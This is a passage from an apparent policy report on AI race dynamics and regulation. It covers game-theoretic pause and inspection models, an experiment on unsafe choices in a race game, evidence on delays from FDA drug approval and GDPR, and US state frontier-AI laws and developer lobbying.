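Less diffusion can help or hurt the leader, depending on the reason for it. If American companies halved the rate of diffusion by guarding their methods better, and Chinese research stayed the same, the catch-up time in the full model would rise from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing Chinese research by a quarter, a crude way to represent chip controls, would raise it to 13.5. But if Chinese developers were keeping up mostly through their own research, with diffusion accounting for 41% of their progress, they would catch up in 7.6 months, leaving the leader less time than Gan assumes.

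Stealing a model's weights closes the gap at once, so theft does not fit this picture of steady copying. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a foreign state, and warns that China could obtain superhuman systems right after an American company builds them. It thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead over China at the superhuman level.

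### A leader that slows but does not stop

In the simple example, a leader that halves its speed never loses its lead. The gap shrinks and levels off near 2.25 units, where the leader's 0.5 units a month equal what the follower gains from research and diffusion together. But if the leader later stopped, the follower could catch up in 6.9 months instead of 12. A leader that cuts its speed to a tenth falls behind after 16.5 months. A leader stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research speed, 0.2 units a month, because diffusion fades to nothing as the two countries draw level.

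In the full model, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace for the same capability and date. The leader can match that pace by using 0.86% of its computing for research, compared with 50% when racing. It can therefore slow down a lot, though not as much as Gan's three companies would want. Under a common rule, they would choose a research share of 0.06%, and with a foreign rival in the model, they would fall behind after about 13.6 months at that share.

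Even if the leader keeps its lead, the follower can still cause a catastrophe. When both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe caused by either is 80%. If the leader keeps its safety research at the usual level and holds its capability research at 2.5%, the best constant share, the probability falls to 57%, and the follower accounts for 33 of those 57 percentage points. A complete 12-month stop, during which the leader moves its research computing into safety, lowers the probability to 29%, but the follower has caught up by the end of it.

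Gan's model also casts doubt on a rule that the AI Futures Project favours, a monthly cap on the risk each company may run. The forecasters like the cap because it would slow companies late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous and could also help most with safety research. In Gan's model, the cap reduces the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the global figure from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up and two very capable, dangerous programmes then run at the same time. Another of the forecasters' proposals, which lets companies use only older models for AI research, raises the global figure to 87%.

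Most of these figures depend on Gan's assumption that once one country completes the takeoff, neither country's AI poses any further risk, perhaps because the winner intervenes to stop the other. If the follower carries on until it has finished too, the probability is 99% when both race and 94% after the leader's 12-month stop. The risk cap also gives 99%, so it no longer looks worse than racing. A long slowdown does better than a short stop. If the leader holds its research at 0.85% of its computing, roughly the lowest share that keeps it ahead, the probability falls to 72%, or to 67% if it also devotes 25% to safety. The benefit of a 12-month stop therefore depends heavily on whether the winner could make the loser's AI harmless, and Gan offers no evidence that it could.

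### When an agreement would hold

A 12-month stop by both countries leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29% when the leader stops alone. The advantage of an agreement is that the stop can last longer. A 24-month stop lowers the probability to 7%, and a 36-month stop lowers it to 2.3%, again assuming that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Without that assumption, the probability with a 24-month stop is 79%.

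In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both stop and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other stops gets 3.2, and the one that stops gets 0.6. Without inspections, each country is therefore tempted to cheat, because it does better by advancing whether or not the other stops.

Inspectors change this if they can catch a cheat early enough. Let C be the payoff when both stop, R the payoff when both race, and T now the payoff from successful cheating. The response window w is the number of months in which the other country can still react in time. The inspection effort m is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an ongoing secret programme, and each unit of it costs a country η. An agreement can hold if some level of m satisfies both parts of this condition:

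ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

The left side is the least inspection that deters cheating, and the right side is the most a country will accept. With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383, and with η set at 27, the right side is 0.056, so the response window must be at least 6.9 months.

When the pause begins, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so that is the window, and m must be at least 0.032. At that level, inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching the follower in time. This is just enough to remove the average gain from cheating, because a 32% chance of falling back to 1.0 and a 68% chance of getting 3.2 average 2.5, the reward for honesty. A government that wanted to make successful cheating unlikely, not just unprofitable, would need far more inspection.

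The window shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same. Both countries keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After a year of compliance the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the burden of the inspections needed to prevent cheating exceeds the agreement's value to either country.

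Halving the cost of inspection would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If a country needed two months to restart its research after discovering a secret programme, the limit would come earlier, in month 10.9. A verified promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend it to month 25.5, because cooperation would be worth more.

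The window is even shorter when the rival is closer. A follower six months behind that kept up without any diffusion could catch up in 6.0 months, or in 4.4 if it also had the leader's computing capacity. Both windows are too short for an agreement even on the first day, unless inspection becomes cheaper.

Each country must also believe that the other would restart after discovering a violation. In the example it would, because the payoff is 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for waiting. But Gan chose milder risks for the example than those in the takeoff model. If a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that caught the follower cheating would prefer to keep waiting, at least until safety research had made a race safer. The agreement could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

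Gan says that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The payoffs also treat overtaking the leader's frozen models as a decisive success, but in the takeoff model it isn't decisive. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts when the 36-month pause ends and still completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example militarily. The finding that a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate is more reliable.

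Hidden progress is also a problem for a country that slows down alone. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. But it has at most 12 months from the day it stops, minus the time it takes to notice how close China is and to restart. If a Chinese company kept its best model in-house, comparisons of released models would not show how close China was.

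### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In Gan's example, a country gains by cheating unless inspectors can catch it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a country might prefer to pause even without inspections. In their model, which has not been peer reviewed, two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. If a state that raced wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. A state that wins after pausing causes no catastrophe.

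Caution reduces a state's chance of winning, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. There the team with the highest score always wins, whereas here a logistic function turns the difference between the two states into a probability:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d/σ))

P is a state's chance of winning, and d is its capability advantage after any penalty for caution. Pausing while its rival races lowers a state's d by 0.15. The parameter σ determines how much luck matters. When σ is 0.1, two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one pauses, the other wins 82% of the time.

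Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. With W at 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each state C. For two equal states and the largest winner's advantage, the formulas give these average payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Pause, rival pauses | Race, rival pauses | Pause, rival races | Race, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
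| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, a state that races has an 82% chance of winning, and a win is worth 0.70 on average (0.85 minus 0.15). Its expected payoff is therefore 0.57, compared with 0.50 if it also pauses. If the rival races, the state gets 0.28 by racing and 0.06 by pausing. Both states therefore race and receive 0.28 each, although each would have received 0.50 if both had paused.

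When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. Racing against a state that pauses gives an average of −0.53, because the small chance of disaster outweighs the prize. Against a rival that races, pausing is slightly better. Racing is always better when C is below about 1.6, and pausing is always better when C is above about 8.9. Between those values, a state does best by copying its rival, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

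A state that is clearly ahead will pause at a lower cost C. With an advantage of 0.2 and C set at 2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both race. If it pauses while the follower races, it wins only 62% of the time, but its average payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.51 because the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%. The follower does better by racing, since that triples its chance of overtaking the leader. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It contradicts the claim that a leader can never gain by slowing down alone, although the follower takes advantage of the leader's restraint.

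The thresholds are sensitive to the other inputs. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost above which equal states always pause drops from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers it to 2.2, because a faster state is then less certain to win. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it. A state that "pauses" can still win, so pausing here means developing superintelligence more slowly and with complete safety.

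The model also does not include time. A pause lowers the payoff by 0.15 whether it lasts a month or a decade, and America's lead of roughly six months cannot be converted into a number on the capability scale. In the model, self-interest does not always favour racing, but the model cannot be used to determine whether it does for the United States and China.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would raise their perceived C. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But Trump has since rescinded that order and dismissed the dangers. Their evidence is stronger for growing concern among researchers and the public than for a lasting change in the governments that would have to agree to a moratorium.

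### How people behaved in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a race game instead of assuming how they would behave. They recruited 471 participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed against one other person. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

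The players earned small amounts in each round, in units worth two pence:

| Your choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The main prize was 100 units, or £2, for whoever was ahead at the end. Only a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

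With a maximum of 60%, a player whose rival always chose safe development could expect 59 units from always choosing safe and 49 from always choosing unsafe. If the rival always chose unsafe, the player could expect 5 units from always choosing safe and 27 from always choosing unsafe. So if both players stuck to one choice throughout, each did best by making the same choice as the other, as in the moratorium model when C is 4.

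Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those with 60%. In each group, about 56% of choices from the second round onwards were unsafe. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. The researchers later added a third group with a maximum risk of 10%, where the figure was 64%. This differs from the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

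The finding in the paper's title comes from a later search through the data. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, being further behind was associated with slightly lower odds of another. A simpler analysis that combines these situations finds no significant effect of position, and its estimate is in the direction of more unsafe choices by the player in front. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

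The rival's last move was a better predictor. If it was unsafe, a player who had just chosen safe had 80 to 90% higher odds of switching. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the increase was only about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations may not be causal, because earlier rounds influence both players.

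If governments behave the same way, an American slowdown could encourage China to slow down too, as the AI Futures Project hopes. But the players were individuals with about £2 at stake, while governments have advisers, voters, armies and years to decide. Governments can also negotiate and send inspectors, whereas the players could only choose a move and watch the result. The game also left out the shared danger central to the other models, since one player's setback did not harm the other.

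The game shows that strangers with no ideology, lobbyists or national pride at stake will often choose the unsafe option when it is faster and pays more. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, they did so more than half the time. The experiment cannot show that rivalry itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology without competition.

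## Medicines and data protection: where the cost of regulation has been measured

Anyone modeling an AI race has to assume how long a delay lasts. Economists have tried to measure such delays in other industries. The record is longest for medicines, because American companies have needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new drugs since before the Second World War.

### The 1962 drug amendments

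Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA objected within 180 days that the drug's safety was unproven. The Kefauver–Harris amendments removed the time limit and required proof that the drug worked. They also let the FDA change or stop a company's clinical trials, so they combined a market-access rule with a development rule. Congress passed them after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept that drug off the American market under the old law.

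Between 1951 and 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Between 1963 and 1970 the average was 16.1. To find out how much of this drop the law had caused, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

n = −2990 + 471X + 46P − 0.67N

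n is the number of new drugs in a year. X and P are the logarithms of prescriptions sold and of spending on doctors about two years earlier, and N is the number of new drugs introduced since 1945. A growing market makes companies want more drugs on sale, and each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. With market figures for the years after 1962, the equation predicts about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was 25 lower on average, and Peltzman attributed the entire decline to the amendments.

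That estimate rests on only 15 annual observations. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so 14 of the 25 missing drugs are a recovery that the equation predicted but that never came. If the number had stayed at 27, the loss would have been about 11 drugs a year. In Peltzman's favour, the equation closely follows the ups and downs before 1962, including the fall to 27.

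A comparison with Britain provides a second check. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but 48% fewer in 1966–71. Peltzman thought this comparison understated the damage, because most new British drugs came from companies with large American sales. Such a company might abandon a drug altogether if the American requirements made it unprofitable. A strict rule in a large market can therefore slow foreign companies too, which people who make the race argument tend to overlook.

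Having fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been selling bad drugs before the 1962 amendments, doctors would have learned from experience and stopped prescribing them, so demand for new drugs would have weakened more over time before the amendments than after. He used the difference to estimate how much money patients had wasted, and found that it was far smaller than the value of the good drugs they lost. The net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all drug purchases. This figure doesn't include the benefit of any injuries the law prevented, because he left drug safety to a separate study.

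### The drug lag

In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell reported that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States from 1962 to 1971. His team at the University of Rochester extended the comparison to March 1979 in a magazine essay, Regulation's *Rx* (1979), and still found three to four times as many. The imbalance later shrank. *The drug lag* counts 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States for 1977 to 1987. Drugs that reached both countries still arrived 1.9 years later in the United States, and the delay ranged from 0.8 years for anti-infective drugs to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs.

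These figures give the delay in years, which Peltzman's do not, but they depend on using Britain as the comparison. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a review of the literature, reports that most studies found long delays in Sweden and Norway as well as the United States, and the shortest in Britain and West Germany. A comparison with Sweden would have made the FDA look much less unusual. British patients also suffered more toxic effects from new drugs, as one would expect where more of them were on sale.

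A company's own decisions can also look like a regulator's delay. Commentators now blame slow European regulators for the new cancer drugs missing from Europe, but a count of missing drugs includes those that a company saw little point in launching. Irene Papanicolas and her colleagues studied the problem, and Brown University School of Public Health (2026) reports that their most striking finding was how companies handled drugs with little advantage over existing treatments.

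### When industry paid for the reviewers

By the 1980s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to decide than about rejections. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA must spend on reviewing their applications. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the number of staff reviewing drugs then rose by 77%, from about 1,300 to 2,300, and that by 2001 fees covered nearly half the cost of reviews. It also found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For priority drugs, which the FDA expects to improve significantly on existing treatments, the median had been steady at 6 months since 1997.

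Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, so a shortage of reviewers had caused much of the earlier wait. But the gains were uneven, and the median approval time for standard drugs with an ingredient new to the American market rose again from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. Approval times also include the months companies spend answering the FDA's objections, and extra reviewers cannot directly shorten that part.

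Whether faster approval made drugs less safe depends on which years are compared. GAO found that 1.56% of the drugs the FDA approved from 1993 to 1996 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000. But between the eight years before the law and the eight years after it, the rate rose only from 3.10% to 3.47%. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to draw conclusions from the four-year figures, and the eight-year figures support that objection. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counts serious new warnings as well as withdrawals, so it has more events to compare. The combined rate was 21.2 per 100 drugs before the law and 26.7 after it.

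The law also set deadlines, and the FDA risked losing fees if it missed more than one in ten. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows that approvals began to bunch just before these dates. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

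Carpenter corrected an earlier version of his research after the FDA found errors in it. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object that the 2012 article also contains errors and leaves out obvious alternative explanations. For instance, a drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline. Carpenter and his colleagues adjust for the disease and the drug's novelty, but those are rough measures of how worrying reviewers found an application.

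Patients may have gained from the law overall, even if the deadlines did some harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000. They base the second figure on drugs that later left the market for safety reasons, so it excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

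### Privacy law, apps and investors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. It does not require companies to get approval before they launch a product, so any slowdown comes from compliance costs and lost advertising income.

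*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47%. The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly as much, so the loss included apps that many people would have installed. Janßen and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that app users would be about a third worse off in the long run.

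This evidence is weak because it lacks a comparison group. The GDPR applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so unaffected apps are hard to find. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of the apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to work with recent versions of Android, then removed those that developers had not updated. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store was subject to the same law but had always removed old apps, and its total barely changed that spring.

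In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey did not include developers who had gone out of business. Still, its results fall far short of showing that the law caused a third of all apps to close, and Google's clear-out probably explains much of the drop.

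*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, uses a better comparison. It compares venture capital investment in young European technology companies with investment in similar companies in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the law. A press release from DCI, a research group that promoted the work, gives a relative fall of 26% in the number of monthly deals and 34% in the average amount per deal. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, which covers the published article, reports a 36% drop in investment. The effect was much weaker between 2016, when the EU adopted the law, and 2018, when regulators could start to enforce it. It was largest for new companies and for those that handled data or sold to consumers.

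MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* quotes two of the economists' caveats. Investors may have been waiting to see how the law would work, in which case some of the money would return. Others may have moved their money to American companies, which would exaggerate the measured effect. For example, if Europe and the United States each had 100 deals a month and ten moved from Europe to the United States, Europe would lose 10% of its deals but end up with 18% fewer than the United States. Anyone worried about a race would mind such a move more than a simple loss, because the rival gains the deals the regulated region loses.

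### Labour law in France and the Porter hypothesis

Economists have also studied how regulation affects innovation in general. In France, companies take on many additional legal duties towards their staff once they have 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), found that the share of companies filing patents drops sharply just below that size. When foreign demand rises, companies just under the threshold also increase their patenting less than others, apparently because growth would push them over it. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. Almost all of the loss is in incremental rather than radical inventions.

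This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison, because companies with 45 and 55 employees are otherwise much alike. It has limited relevance to frontier AI, though, because companies lose their incentive to grow only when they are close to the threshold, and OpenAI and Google are far above any threshold a legislator would choose. A smaller developer might limit its growth if a law applied only above a certain amount of computing power or revenue.

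Michael Porter, a business scholar at Harvard, proposed in 1991 that regulation could have the opposite effect. He was writing about pollution, which he saw as a sign that a company was wasting materials. He argued that a well-designed rule sets a goal and leaves the method to the company, which may then find improvements worth at least as much as compliance costs. The evidence for this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is mixed. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries facing higher pollution-control costs later spent more on research, but found little sign that they produced more patents. Later studies have fairly often found that environmental rules lead to new environmental technology, but much less often that they make companies more productive overall.

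A testing requirement for AI might likewise produce better tests and safeguards without helping anyone build more capable models faster. It might even take researchers away from building them. Porter's argument is most plausible where safety and commercial value overlap, for example if customers will pay more for an AI agent that does not exceed its instructions.

### AI products that reached Europe late

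Several AI products have arrived in the EU months after their American launch. The companies blamed laws on privacy or competition, not laws on AI safety:

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Gap | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR |

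The cause is clearest for Bard. Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises Google in the EU, said in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it the information it needed about the product. For Apple, the main evidence is the company's own statement that the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open their systems to competitors, might force it to weaken its users' security. Apple was campaigning against the law at the time, so it had a reason to make the law's drawbacks visible.

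Meta's 18-month delay overstates the effect of the GDPR. The company did not launch its assistant widely outside the United States until April 2024, so the law accounts for at most 11 months. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta postponed its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. This is the only one of the three cases in which the law affected training as well as release, and it affected one source of data without slowing the work. Meta released its next major model, Llama 3.1, in July 2024. Google likewise gave Bard a stronger model in May 2023, while Europeans were still waiting for the old one.

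Italy's regulator also used the same privacy law against a Chinese developer. In January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's chatbot becoming famous, it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek claimed that European law did not apply to it. The regulator had done the same to ChatGPT two years earlier, and ChatGPT returned after about four weeks, once OpenAI had made changes. The DeepSeek order applied only to the service, and Italians could still download the model's open weights.

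### A queue for frontier models

The FDA's experience suggests that the number of testers could matter more to AI developers than the length of the tests. Suppose a government office can assess 12 models a year and companies submit 18. After a year, six models are waiting, and a company that submits a new one will wait six months, even if each assessment takes only a few weeks. Six months is roughly America's lead over China. Hiring 50% more testers would prevent the queue. Fees could pay for them, as they do at the FDA, and industry would also fund the proposed Frontier AI Standards Body. If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, a strict deadline would be a poor substitute for enough testers, because the testers would rush in the last few weeks before it.

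Chinese companies that wanted to sell in the United States would wait in the same queue. As with the British drugmakers, the effect on them would depend on how much they earn there. A developer that makes its money in China and publishes its weights has little reason to delay a model for American testers.

The drug figures can't be applied directly to AI. A drug can take most of a decade to develop and then sell for many years, so its maker can survive a 14-month review. For a frontier model, 14 months is more than twice the American lead, and the developer would have built a successor before the first model went on sale. But a drug company can do almost nothing with a drug that is waiting for approval, whereas an AI developer can keep using its model internally. An AI company would therefore lose more of its sales to a long review than a drugmaker would, but less of its progress.

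Mistakes are also harder to correct once a developer has published a model's weights, because neither the developer nor a regulator can withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. By contrast, a manufacturer can recall a dangerous drug that the FDA has approved, and an AI company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers.

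## State laws and the developers' changing positions

No American state makes an AI developer wait for approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must wait for the FDA. California came closest in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of either.

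Under SB 1047, the developer would have made that judgement itself, but the state's attorney general could have challenged it in court. A cautious company might have held a model back for as long as its lawyers had doubts. The bill could therefore have delayed both training and release, though nobody could say by how much.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. Meta and many academics feared that anyone who published an open-weight model would be liable for what other people did with it. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate AI because it mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security. The best-known objections did not centre on China. Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener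 Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* summarises the reply in which Wiener pointed out that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He answered the warning that companies would leave California by saying that the bill applied to anyone doing business there.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses.

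### Laws that require disclosure

Newsom then appointed an expert group, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Wiener's office said it would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law "to establish a level playing field", which is the reasoning behind a common rule.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the law requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. All developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

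New York, Illinois and California have since passed related laws:

| Law | Timing | Main requirement | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Only while the company finishes its report and the safeguards it has promised |
| RAISE Act, New York | From January 2027 | Similar disclosures, with incident reports within 72 hours | As for SB 53 |
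| SB 315, Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Similar disclosures, checked by outside auditors | Auditors check the disclosures and do not approve models |
| SB 813, California | Signed September 2026 | A state agency sets criteria for designating independent assessors | No, because developers need not hire them |
| AB 1405, California | Registry by 2029 | AI auditors must register and meet standards of independence | No, because it regulates the auditors |

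The details of the two newest California laws come from Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). The New York legislature's original version of its act went further and, like SB 1047, banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature removed that ban in negotiations, which brought the act close to SB 53.

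Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI lobbied against it. OpenAI now says it supports all five laws. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that OpenAI "has supported" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He had argued for weakening SB 53 a year earlier.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so a company that has promised a safeguard before release can no longer skip it to save time. But the company writes the framework and can revise it. Opponents of the bill complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, but they did not predict long delays.

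OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. It attributed them to the security measures it had added to its own training and testing, not to SB 53. The law's separate effect would be hard to measure, because the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks and model reports before it required them to. If OpenAI's release dates slipped in 2026, an outsider could not easily tell whether legal review, engineering work or government testing had caused the delay.

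### What the developers asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful models. Google preferred to leave oversight to existing agencies. In June, the investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, was already using the race with China as an argument, writing that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it.

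In March 2025 OpenAI made the same argument in its comments on the White House's planned AI strategy. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would work with the federal government and be exempt from state laws. One stated purpose was to offset any benefit to China from American companies having to comply with burdensome state rules. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. Meta stressed that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones. Anthropic also wrote about competition with China, but asked for tighter chip controls and more government capacity to test models.

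OpenAI repeated its case in August 2025 as SB 53 moved through the legislature. OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race while California's technology companies were tangled in state rules on transistors. The letter itself, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), made a more modest request. Transformer reports that Lehane wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code covers much of the same ground as SB 53, so OpenAI was objecting less to California's requirements than to a separate state version of them.

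Campaign funding was divided in the same way. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025, had more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It first announced that it would target Alex Bores, the New York assembly member behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. The committee argued that such state laws would help China win. Meta set up its own committees to support candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI came to list the RAISE Act among the laws it had supported, although Brockman had used his own money to fund a campaign against the law's sponsor. This contrast is a good reason to treat published policy statements with some care.

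In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026) reviews it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. The blueprint's central measure is a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before each release. However, CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release anyway. Even alarming results could therefore not delay a release beyond the deadline. Khan notes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. The blueprint also left "severe risk" undefined and relied on tests for self-improvement and loss of control that did not yet exist.

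Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that the three companies' leaders now agreed on outside testing before release but not on who should make the final decision.

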